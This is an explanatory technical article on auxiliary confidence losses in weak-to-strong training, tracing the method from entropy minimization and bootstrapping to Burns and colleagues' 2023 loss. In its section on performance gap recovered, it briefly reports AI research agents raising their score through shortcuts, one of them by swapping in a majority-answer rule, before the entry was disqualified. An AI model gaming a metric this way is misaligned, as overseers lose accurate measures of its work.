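# Auxiliary confidence losses in weak-to-strong training

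## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

An auxiliary confidence loss is a term in a model's training objective that makes the model learn partly from its own predictions and partly from the labels in its training data. It is meant for labels that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to train a capable language model on the answers of a much less capable one. This setup, called weak-to-strong training, is a small-scale stand-in for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

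Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's wishes or is safe to run, so the reviewer's labels would contain errors, and the model would train on them. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the research, calls humans in that position "weak supervisors".

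Directly testing how well people can supervise a more capable model is difficult. In 2023 no model surpassed its overseers in every area, and where a model does surpass them, they lack the correct answers needed to score it. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large model in place of the more capable system, on tasks whose answers the experimenters knew.

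### The three-step experiment

Both models come to the experiment pretrained, which for a language model means that it has already learned to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Finetuning is the shorter training that follows, on labelled examples of one task. The experiment finetunes three times:

1. A small pretrained model learns the task from correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor. It then predicts the answers to examples outside its training set, and these predictions are the weak labels.
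2. A large pretrained model, the strong student, learns the task from the weak labels alone.
3. Another copy of the large model learns the task from correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues converted 22 public benchmarks, on subjects from science to sentiment, into yes-or-no form. Each multiple-choice question became several question-and-answer pairs, labelled 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the two classes balanced so that guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept all pairs about the same question in the same half, because otherwise the supervisor would label examples it had already studied, and its labels would be better than its real ability warrants. The models belonged to the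 GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

The procedure can be applied to any pair of models, and later work has kept it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lists the same three steps as the common pipeline. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used them with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, on tasks that involved judging chat answers, mathematical solutions and code.

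Burns and colleagues point out that the experiment may make the problem look easier than it is, because a future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may copy human mistakes more readily than today's students copy those of a small model.

### Soft labels, hard labels and cross-entropy

A hard label is a definite answer, 0 or 1. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 when the supervisor gives "yes" a 70% chance. The weak labels were soft in the language tasks. In a separate set of chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, the label was the move the supervisor rated most likely.

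The student also produces a probability. Its last layer computes a number z, called the logit, which can take any value, and the sigmoid function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. Binary cross-entropy then measures how far p lies from the target y:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

When the target is 1, only the first term remains. The loss is then about 0.11 if the student predicts 0.9, and about 2.30 if it makes a confident mistake and predicts 0.1.

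Training needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the logit changes. The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplied together, they leave

dL/dz = p − y

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is the prediction p minus the target y. Each training step moves the logit in the opposite direction, in proportion to this difference, so p moves toward y.

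Under this rule, a hard target of 1 always pushes p up at least a little, because p never quite reaches 1. A soft target of 0.7 stops pushing p up once p = 0.7, and at p = 0.95 the gradient is +0.25, which pushes p back down. The student thus learns the supervisor's uncertainty along with its answers. If the correct answer is "yes" and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, a student at 0.9 gets a gradient of +0.6, which pushes it away from the correct answer.

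Naive finetuning trains the student on the weak labels with this loss alone. Researchers compare the confidence loss against this baseline.

### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little about how well the student has coped with bad labels, since a large model may score well on an easy task under almost any supervision. Burns and colleagues place the student on a scale between the supervisor and the ceiling instead, and call its position the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

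PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75%, and the ceiling model, which is trained on correct labels, 80%. The student recovers 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

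Performance gap recovered (PGR) is relative to the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on images, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two newer models. The smaller model reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The larger reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 0.42 because its ceiling was 74.9%, which left a much larger gap to recover. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close together. If the gap is two points, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.

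A high PGR also does not prove that the student learned anything from its supervisor, so a reader has to check separately how the student reached its score. In the 2026 experiments of Wen and colleagues, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat judgments and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then worked on the same task for five days and reached 0.97. Some of the agents' other attempts raised the score through shortcuts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an agent that noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and used that rule instead of the supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entry.

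### Why perfect imitation gains nothing

Cross-entropy on weak labels is lowest when the student's prediction equals the supervisor's on every example. A student that reached this minimum would reproduce the supervisor's errors along with its correct labels, so its accuracy would equal the supervisor's and its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues argue that naive finetuning should reach this minimum with unlimited training data. Real training runs stop short of it because the data are finite and the student passes over them only a few times. But when the gap between the two models was large, they saw students drift toward their supervisors' errors within a single pass.

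"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how much a student imitates its supervisor by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which both give the same answer. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they differ, so the number of questions the student gets right is the supervisor's number, plus the supervisor's errors that the student corrects, minus the supervisor's right answers that the student gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 test questions right. To get 75 right, the student must disagree with it at least 15 times, so agreement can be at most 85%. The student could also reach 75 by correcting 25 errors and getting wrong 10 questions that the supervisor got right, in which case agreement would be 65%.

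A student's agreement with its supervisor can also show that it copied the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right on 60 questions and the student agrees with it on 70, they share at least 10 mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after naive finetuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so those students must have copied some of its errors.

A student that beats its supervisor must therefore depart from the supervisor's answers, including, once the training data cover the task well, some of the labels it trained on. Theorists have put this into an inequality. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the student's gain to the size of its disagreement with the supervisor, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) states the relation as

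student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

Here misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the weak labels, and ε is a residual that depends on the student and supervisor. The inequality guarantees a gain only if the misfit is larger than ε. Disagreeing with the supervisor does not by itself improve accuracy. If a student copied the 60%-accurate supervisor and then reversed a random fifth of its answers, out of 100 questions it would correct 8 errors and make 12 right answers wrong, so its accuracy would fall to 56%.

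Whether a student's disagreement with its supervisor is useful depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student can learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a student learning a linear rule on fixed features inherits the part of the supervisor's error that those features can express and filters out the rest. In two constructed cases, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the large errors fall where the student can represent them. The proof relies on linearity, which full finetuning of a language model breaks, so it explains a mechanism but does not predict numbers for real models.

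### What the student already knows

The student can gain by not copying its supervisor's errors. More hopefully, it may already be able to do the task before it sees any labels. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then need only show which of the model's abilities the task calls for.

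When a student model is finetuned on thousands of question-and-answer pairs labelled by a weaker supervisor that is right 70% of the time, it could learn to say yes when the answer is true, which matches 70% of the labels, or to say yes when the supervisor would, which matches all of them. Cross-entropy favours the second rule. Pretraining favours the first if the student has learned a lot about which statements are true and very little about how that particular supervisor answers. Whether the student beats its supervisor depends on which influence is stronger during a short finetuning run.

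The student can be less accurate than its supervisor before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% when trained by a supervisor with 70% accuracy. It explores an explanation based on complementary knowledge, in which each model correctly answers some questions that the other gets wrong and the trained student combines part of the knowledge of both.

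*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that pretraining matters. It tests hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later snapshots surpassed their supervisors, and the transition was fairly sharp. The paper proposes an explanation using a mathematical model, in which a student that starts from random parameters stays close to that useless starting point even when it trains on correct labels. Pretraining can put the student close enough to the right solution that imperfect labels still move it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops its progress. The model uses a task chosen so that no student could learn it from scratch, and the paper acknowledges other theoretical work in which students gain without pretraining, so its case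 is strongest for language models.

Pretraining also complicates the analogy with human oversight. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that questions like those in one of their science benchmarks appeared in some form in the GPT-4 models' pretraining text, so the students may have already learned human-level answers. Knowledge beyond any human's would not appear in that text and might be harder to elicit with labels. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students were pretrained on images without labels and still outperformed AlexNet.

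In OpenAI's experiments, students finetuned only on a weaker supervisor's labels nearly always outperformed the supervisor, but in most settings they remained far below what they could achieve with ground-truth labels. An auxiliary confidence loss trains the student toward a blend of the weak label and the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no. When the two disagree, the rounded prediction partly offsets the weak label, so the student can still disagree with its supervisor after training.

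## 2004 to 2019: entropy minimization and training on a model's own predictions

Training a model on its own predictions predates weak-to-strong training. The idea grew out of semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the available examples have labels, and researchers later applied it to datasets that contain wrong labels. Burns and colleagues describe their confidence loss as related to methods from both fields, and most of its parts appear in papers published between 2004 and 2019.

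### A penalty for uncertain predictions

Labelling examples usually costs much more than collecting them, so a classifier's developers often have far more examples than labels. Ordinary training cannot use the unlabelled ones, because cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out that changing the loss does not by itself solve this problem. A classifier's probabilities always sum to one over the classes, so an unlabelled example, which could belong to any class, fits every classifier equally well. Unlabelled examples help only if the developer assumes some relation between where examples lie and which class they belong to.

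Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated. Earlier statistical work had shown, for particular kinds of distribution, that unlabelled examples are less informative the more the classes overlap. When two classes overlap completely, an example's position gives no information about its class.

As a measure of overlap they took conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the example is known. For a yes-or-no question to which the model answers "yes" with probability p, the entropy is

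H(p) = −[ p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) ]

This is binary cross-entropy with the model's own prediction in place of the target. It peaks at about 0.69 when p = 0.5, falls to 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.06 at p = 0.99, and reaches zero when the model is certain. Training then looks for the parameters that maximize

C = Σ log p(correct class) − λ Σ H(p)

where the sum of log-probabilities runs over the labelled examples and the sum of entropies over the unlabelled ones. The number λ sets how much an uncertain prediction costs. At λ = 0 the unlabelled data drop out and ordinary supervised training remains.

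The penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior. Suppose a developer believes, before seeing any labels, that the average entropy H is small. The prior over model parameters that expresses only this belief is proportional to exp(−λH), and adding its logarithm to the usual objective gives the criterion above. The entropy term is therefore an assumption about the data, and the method works only to the extent that the assumption holds.

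The penalty is also the same for a prediction of 0.01 as for one of 0.99, so the labelled examples have to determine which class the model predicts. A very flexible model could easily keep the penalty low by switching abruptly from one class to the other in the gaps between data points. Grandvalet and Bengio added a smoothness penalty to prevent this.

One set of experiments used artificial data with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in 50 dimensions. The classifier was logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through the sigmoid function. It was trained on 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Over 75 settings, the error averaged 14.9% without the unlabelled data and 14.1% with the entropy penalty. Logistic regression trained with every label reached 10.4%, so the penalty gave a little under a fifth of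 the improvement that labelling all the data would have given. The gain was largest where the clouds overlapped least, as the assumption predicts. On a set of 375 photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, but this difference was within the margin of error.

### The cluster assumption

The penalty assumes that examples close together share a class, which researchers call the cluster assumption. In an equivalent version, associated with Chapelle and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005), the boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples.

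Rigollet's *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (2007) traces the cluster assumption to work by Seeger in 2000 and states it mathematically in a form that lets a classifier learn quickly from both labelled and unlabelled examples. Mey and Loog call the assumption very strong because, when it holds, it can make learning exponentially fast. Once the clusters are known, labels are needed only to determine which class each cluster belongs to.

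The entropy penalty can use clusters in unlabelled data to help place a decision boundary. Suppose six unlabelled examples lie on a line in two clusters, one at −3, −2 and −1 and the other at 1, 2 and 3. The model's logit is 2(x − b), so it answers "yes" above the boundary b. With the boundary at 2, in the middle of the right-hand cluster, the model is undecided about the example at 2 and fairly unsure about its neighbours, and the average entropy is about 0.24. With the boundary at 0, in the gap between the clusters, the average is about 0.16. The penalty is therefore lower when the boundary is in the gap, and computing it requires no labels.

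If the right-hand cluster does contain only "yes" examples, the move corrects an error. But suppose the task is to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the left-hand cluster holds film reviews while the right-hand one holds restaurant reviews. Each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the correct boundary cuts through the middle of both clusters. Reviews near that boundary increase the entropy penalty, so minimizing the penalty pulls the boundary toward the gap between the clusters. A classifier with its boundary in that gap would confidently separate film reviews from restaurant reviews, but would tell favourable from unfavourable correctly only half the time.

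Grandvalet and Bengio tested such a case by keeping their two clouds but making the class depend on which of two coordinates was larger. This property was unrelated to the clouds, so the correct boundary ran through the middle of each. With the entropy penalty, the error was almost the same as with the labelled data alone, because they had chosen λ by cross-validation, which trains on part of the labelled data and checks the result on the rest. The penalty did not help on the held-out labels, so this procedure set λ close to zero. Methods without an adjustable weight like λ did badly. A mixture model, which fits the clouds directly, made more errors the more unlabelled data it received. A method that spreads labels between neighbouring points had an error of about 50%, although it had also done poorly when the clouds matched the classes, because 50 dimensions are too many for it.

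That safeguard needs correct labels. In weak-to-strong training the only labels are the supervisor's, so a check against them would favour whichever setting copies the supervisor best. A developer who adds an entropy penalty there has to assume that the student's internal representation separates the classes. Pretraining might well separate true statements from false ones, but it could separate statements by topic or style at least as clearly.

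### Pseudo-labels

Self-training is an older method related to entropy minimization. A classifier labels the examples it is confident about, adds them to its training set and trains again. Grandvalet and Bengio showed that a version of this procedure optimizes their criterion with λ fixed at 1. They expected smaller values to work better because they limit the influence of the unlabelled data. They also suggested raising λ slowly during training, which should help the model avoid settling on a poor solution early.

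Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, turned self-training into a recipe for neural networks. At every training step the network predicts the class of each unlabelled example, and the class with the highest probability becomes that example's label, as if it were true. With L for the cross-entropy, y for a true label, y′ for a pseudo-label and f and f′ for the network's predictions on labelled and unlabelled examples, the loss is

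Loss = average of L(y, f) over labelled examples + w(t) × average of L(y′, f′) over unlabelled examples

In the basic version, the weight w(t) is zero for the first 100 passes over the data, rises linearly to 3 by pass 600 and stays there. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs training even on the labelled examples, while too low a weight gains little from the unlabelled ones. The warm-up of the 2023 confidence loss follows the same logic, that a network's predictions should not become its targets until they are useful.

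Lee tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, after discarding most of the labels. With 100 labels left, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. With 600 it fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and with 3,000 from 3.72% to 2.80%. The results with 100 labels depended heavily on which images kept their labels, and the margin of error was a percentage point or more, but the gain was several times larger.

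Lee describes the method as equivalent in effect to entropy minimization. Training a network toward its own most likely class moves every prediction toward 0 or 1, which lowers its entropy. In the experiment with 600 labels, pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabelled images and from 0.0317 to 0.0114 on unseen test images. Handwritten digits suit the cluster assumption well, since two images of a 3 look much more alike than a 3 and a 7 do.

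### Bootstrapping on noisy labels

Lee's method kept the given labels and used the network's own predictions to label the remaining examples. In many datasets every example has a label but some labels are wrong, which is closer to the position of a strong student. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proposed training on a mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction. As the network improves, it corrects more labels, and the better labels improve it further. The name refers to pulling oneself up by one's own bootstraps.

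They tried two versions. For a yes-or-no task, write y for the given label, p for the prediction and α for the share of the target that comes from the network. Soft bootstrapping mixes in the probability itself:

target = (1 − α) y + α p

Hard bootstrapping rounds the prediction before mixing it in:

target = (1 − α) y + α r, where r = 1 if p > 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise

In both versions, the loss is the cross-entropy between the prediction and this target. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the hard version equals (1 − α) times the cross-entropy to the given label plus α times the cross-entropy to the rounded prediction. Burns and colleagues rewrite their confidence loss in this form, with the weak label as y. The only difference is that Reed and colleagues round at 0.5, whereas the 2023 loss sets a new threshold for each batch to keep the student from giving every example the same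 answer.

Soft bootstrapping also minimizes entropy, because the part of its loss that comes from the network's own prediction is the cross-entropy of p with itself, which is H(p). This holds only if the gradient accounts for the target changing with p. If the software treats the target as fixed, the gradient with respect to the logit is p − (1 − α)y − αp = (1 − α)(p − y). The network's own prediction then has no effect as a target, and training is naive finetuning with smaller steps. Hard bootstrapping does not depend on this detail, because a rounded prediction stays at 0 or 1 when p changes slightly.

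The hard version also did better in the experiments. On MNIST digits whose labels the researchers had scrambled, it came close to a more elaborate method that learned the pattern of the scrambling, while the soft version only slightly beat ordinary training. The best value of α was 0.2 for the hard version and 0.05 for the soft one. On a set of faces each labelled with one of seven emotions, which people often disagree about, accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard bootstrapping.

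Bootstrapping's largest gain came on detecting people in photographs. Annotators rarely mark every person in a picture, so a network that correctly finds an unmarked person is penalized. To lower the loss, it must learn to tell marked people from unmarked ones, which is a useless skill. A student that learns its supervisor's mistakes is in much the same position. Average precision, a score that combines how many people the network finds with how many of its detections are right, rose from 30.9% to 44.6% with hard bootstrapping and to 43.6% with soft. Most of this improvement did not require the new loss, since an existing trick that ignored the four most confident detections in each image reached 44.1%. When the task covered 200 categories of object, the gain shrank to half a point, from 39.8% to 40.3%.

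Reed and colleagues warned that letting a network override its labels too readily could produce a "delusional agent". They started with a network already trained on the given labels, so that its predictions had some basis before they were used in the training target.

### A separate weight for each label

A fixed α discounts correct labels as much as wrong ones, and a small α hardly corrects the wrong ones. For example, if the wrong label is 0, the student correctly predicts 0.9, and α = 0.2, the target is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so each step still pushes the student's prediction down. Once the prediction falls below 0.5, it rounds to 0, and the target becomes 0 too, the same as the wrong label.

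Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, gave each example its own weight. They relied on the observation that image classifiers usually fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. For a while during training, the mislabelled examples therefore have a higher loss, which can help identify the wrong labels.

After every pass over the data, their method computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss ℓ of each example and rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1. It then fits two curves to the distribution of losses, one for clean examples and one for mislabelled ones. The curves come from the beta family, which can bunch up close to zero as the losses of clean examples do. Bayes' rule turns the fit into a probability that a given label is wrong:

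w = λ₁ b₁(ℓ) / ( λ₀ b₀(ℓ) + λ₁ b₁(ℓ) )

Here b₀ and b₁ are the fitted curves for clean and mislabelled examples, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the estimated shares of each in the data. The method uses w in place of α, so the training target is (1 − w) times the label plus w times the network's rounded prediction. It doesn't need a set of examples whose labels are known to be correct.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a given percentage of the labels replaced by random ones. The accuracies at the end of training were as follows.

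| Method | No noise | 20% random labels | 50% random labels | 80% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 93.7% | 81.8% | 55.9% | 25.3% |
| Hard bootstrapping, fixed weight 0.2 | 93.8% | 81.4% | 56.4% | 25.7% |
| Hard bootstrapping, weight per example | 92.9% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 64.2% |

The fixed weight made almost no difference at any noise level, while individual weights more than doubled the final accuracy at 80% noise. Individual weights slightly reduced accuracy when all the labels were correct. The gap at 80% noise is much smaller if each run is judged by its best accuracy instead of its final accuracy. Ordinary training reached 67.8% before it fit the wrong labels, and training with individual weights peaked at 71.7%. The individual weights mainly prevented the later drop in accuracy, so a developer who knew when to stop ordinary training could have had most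 of the benefit without them. The soft version with individual weights finished at only 27.8%, which again favours rounding.

Random label noise is also fairly mild, because the correct label remains the most common one for every class. At the 80% noise level, 28% of cat pictures are still labeled "cat", since random labels are sometimes right by chance, compared with 8% for each wrong label, such as "dog" or "ship". A weak supervisor's errors are less scattered. Burns and colleagues describe them as dependent on the particular example and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

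The results of Arazo and colleagues on Clothing1M support the same conclusion. This dataset contains a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, which mostly name a class that looks like the right one. Their method reached a little over 71% accuracy, against a little over 69% for ordinary training and 72.23% for the best earlier method. They finetuned a pretrained network and found that one pass over the data was enough for it to fit the errors. Mislabelled examples then no longer had clearly higher losses, so the noise model had little basis for identifying them. Weak-to-strong training also finetunes a pretrained model briefly on systematic errors, so the clean separation of losses in the CIFAR-10 experiments may not carry over to it.

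### How hard each method pushes

Soft targets, hard targets and entropy penalties all push predictions toward certainty, but their gradients differ. When the logit z is positive, the model leans toward "yes".

The derivative of the entropy H with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. Multiplying by p(1 − p), the derivative of p with respect to z, gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Training lowers the entropy, so it pushes the logit z up with strength z p(1 − p). For a hardened self-label, the target is 1 and the gradient of cross-entropy is p − 1, so training pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p.

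Near the decision boundary, a hardened label produces a much larger gradient than the entropy penalty. At z = 0.1, the model predicts p ≈ 0.525. The gradient with respect to z has magnitude 0.1 × 0.525 × 0.475 ≈ 0.025 for the entropy penalty and 0.475 for the hardened label, which is about nineteen times as large.

| Logit z | Prediction p | Push from the entropy penalty | Push from a hardened self-label |
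|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.018 |

The two pushes are equal at a logit of about 1.28, where the model predicts 0.78. The hardened label pushes harder below that point, and the entropy penalty pushes harder above it. The entropy penalty leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged and mostly strengthens predictions that already lean one way. The hardened label's push jumps at z = 0 from nearly one half in one direction to nearly one half in the other, so it turns even a faint leaning into a firm answer. It does this whether the leaning is correct or mistaken, which is the root of confirmation bias.

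The difference matters most when the weak label disagrees with the student's prediction. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3 while the student gives it p = 0.525. The weak label pushes the student's logit down with a strength of 0.525 − 0.3 = 0.225. A hardened label pushes it up with a strength of 1 − 0.525 = 0.475. If the additional term uses the hardened label and both terms have a weight of one half, the net push is (0.475 − 0.225) / 2 = 0.125 upward. If nothing else affects this example, the prediction settles at 0.65, the average of 0.3 and 1, so the student keeps its correct answer.

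With the entropy penalty, the net push is about 0.1 downward. Once the student's prediction falls below one half, the penalty also pushes it towards "no", the supervisor's answer. The prediction settles near 0.10, so the student is more confident in the mistake than the supervisor was. Under these weights, even a student that begins at 0.95 ends up there, because the weak label pulls down harder than the entropy penalty pushes up at every prediction above one half. A real network shares its parameters across examples, so no single logit moves this freely, but the calculation shows how an entropy penalty can amplify a weak label's error where a hardened label counteracts it.

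Burns and colleagues also tried two entropy penalties, H(p) itself and one that rewarded the squared distance of the prediction from one half. Like H(p), the squared version pushes only weakly near the decision boundary. Its push is 2(p − 0.5) p(1 − p), or about 0.012 at z = 0.1. Both penalties helped in preliminary experiments that trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but they generally did less well than the confidence loss when the whole model was finetuned. The finetuning result is consistent with the weak gradients near the boundary, although Burns and colleagues did not test that explanation and caution that they had not fully tuned every method.

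Lee's claim of equivalence is exactly true if the model refreshes its pseudo-labels at every step and the entropy is replaced with exp(−|z|), where z is the logit. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this function because it has the same general shape as the entropy and is easier to analyse. When z is positive, the function equals exp(−z), which is also the matching loss for a pseudo-label of "yes", so the two procedures update the parameters identically. The proof does not carry over to the true entropy near z = 0, where the entropy has a rounded top but exp(−|z|) has a sharp peak and so pushes hard at the boundary, as a hardened label does.

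### Can self-training remove a supervisor's bias?

Chen and colleagues proved that, in one setting, training a model on its own predictions corrects its errors rather than entrenching them. A classifier first learns from labelled data in which a feature correlates with the label, then continues training on unlabelled data from a population in which the two are unrelated. They call such a feature spurious. Their example is a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, in which race correlates with the outcome only because of how the sample was selected.

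The proof uses a linear classifier with weights w₁ on the signal (the features that determine the class) and w₂ on the spurious features. After learning from the biased sample, the classifier relies somewhat on both. Training then minimizes the average of exp(−|z|) on the unlabelled population and rescales all the weights to a fixed total length after each step. By the theorem, w₂ shrinks to nearly zero. Bringing it below a small number ε takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) and a number of unlabelled examples that grows as 1/ε⁴.

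The loss has no term for the spurious features, but it still penalizes relying on them for confident examples. In the new population, these features add noise to the logit that is unrelated to the class. If the signal alone gives an example a logit of 3, its loss is exp(−3), about 0.050. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average loss to about 0.081, because a drop in the logit adds more loss than an equal rise removes. Confident examples therefore have a lower loss when the classifier drops the noise. The opposite is true of an example for which the signal gives a logit of 0. Its loss is 1 without the noise and about 0.52 on average with it, since any noise moves the logit away from the boundary. Relying more on the spurious features therefore lowers the loss for that example.

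Whether self-training removes the bias depends on which kind of example has more influence on training. Chen and colleagues give a case in which the classifier ignores the signal entirely. Every example is then of the second kind, and entropy minimization increases the classifier's reliance on the spurious features. In another case, the classifier is extremely confident on most examples and a few lie at the boundary. The average loss is small, but the confident examples have almost no gradient, so the few at the boundary dominate the updates and the bias grows.

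The theorem's assumptions exclude such cases. The signal has to form well-separated clusters that are neither too wide nor too narrow, so that the examples spread continuously from confident to unconfident. The starting classifier has to be fairly accurate on the new population and not rely too heavily on the spurious features. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with multilayer networks on altered versions of MNIST and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The results agreed with the theory, including the need for a decent starting classifier.

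Burns and colleagues cite this paper, and another by Wei and colleagues from the same year, as evidence that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. The parallel with weak-to-strong training is attractive. The weak labels would give the student a roughly correct but biased start, and training on its own predictions would correct the remaining errors. This would also explain the warm-up, since the student needs to be fairly accurate before it trains on its own predictions.

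Two conditions of the proof are hard to meet in weak-to-strong training, however. Chen and colleagues drop the labels once the starting classifier exists and continue with self-training alone, whereas the confidence loss keeps the weak labels in the target throughout, so the supervisor's bias affects every step. More importantly, the proof needs a population in which the misleading feature is unrelated to the right answer. In the standard experiment, the student's examples come from the same distribution as the supervisor's. If long, fluent answers are more often correct in that data, and the supervisor has learned to favour length and fluency, the student's unlabelled examples contain the same correlation, and its own predictions provide no signal against relying on it.

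## December 2023: the auxiliary confidence loss, term by term

Burns and colleagues wanted a student model to learn the task its supervisor was meant to teach without also learning the supervisor's mistakes. They reasoned that training should keep pulling the student toward what it had learned in pretraining, so they added a term to the loss to do this. The resulting loss is a version of hard bootstrapping that replaces the noisy label with a weak one, increases the added term's weight during training, and changes the threshold from batch to batch.

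### The formula

Let w be the weak label for a question, p the student's probability of "yes" and r the student's hardened prediction. With CE(p, y) for the binary cross-entropy between a prediction p and a target y, the loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(p, w) + α CE(p, r), where r = 1 if p > t and r = 0 otherwise

The term weighted by 1 − α is the naive finetuning loss. The auxiliary term, weighted by α, pulls p toward whichever answer the student already favours. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold t for every batch so that half the predictions lie above it. This keeps the student from drifting toward the same answer for every question.

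Burns and colleagues capped α at 0.75 for their largest students and at 0.5 for the others. At 0.75 the student's own answer counts three times as much as the supervisor's, and at 0.5 the two count equally. They do not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a much larger student is more often right when it disagrees with its supervisor. They tuned the settings of their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets, and kept the full GPT-4 model out of the tuning. However, they compared students with the correct answers many times while developing the methods, so nobody could choose α this way for a model that knows more than its overseers.

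The weight rises linearly from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training, then stays constant. The student goes through its training set twice, so this warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass.

The warm-up matters because a student's first answers may have little to do with the task. A pretrained language model ends in a layer that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Burns and colleagues replaced it with a layer that has two outputs, "0" and "1", initialized with the weights the model had used to score those two tokens. Before finetuning, the student's probability for "1" therefore reflects how likely it was to continue the text with "1". Early training on the weak labels has to teach it that "1" now means "this answer is correct".

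### One batch, step by step

Each batch holds 32 questions. Training on one batch goes as follows.

1. Take 32 questions and their weak labels, which the supervisor produced beforehand.
2. Compute α from s, the fraction of training already completed. While s is below 0.2, α is its maximum times s/0.2. After that, α is its maximum.
3. Run the student on all 32 questions and record its probability p for each.
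4. Choose the threshold t so that 16 of the 32 probabilities lie above it.
5. Set r = 1 for those 16 questions and r = 0 for the other 16.
6. Compute the loss for each question from p, w, r and α, and average the 32 losses.
7. Change the student's weights by one small step that lowers this average.

The method adds almost no computation, because r comes from probabilities the loss already needs. Each hardened prediction is used for only one step. When a question comes up again in the second pass, the student makes a new prediction, and r may be different.

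### One mixed target

As in hard bootstrapping, the two terms together equal the cross-entropy to a single target T:

L = CE(p, T), where T = (1 − α)w + αr

Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the weak label is 0.2 and α = 0.75. The cross-entropy to the weak label is 1.863 and the cross-entropy to r = 1 is 0.105, so the weighted sum is 0.25 × 1.863 + 0.75 × 0.105 = 0.545. The mixed target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, and the student's cross-entropy to this target is also 0.545.

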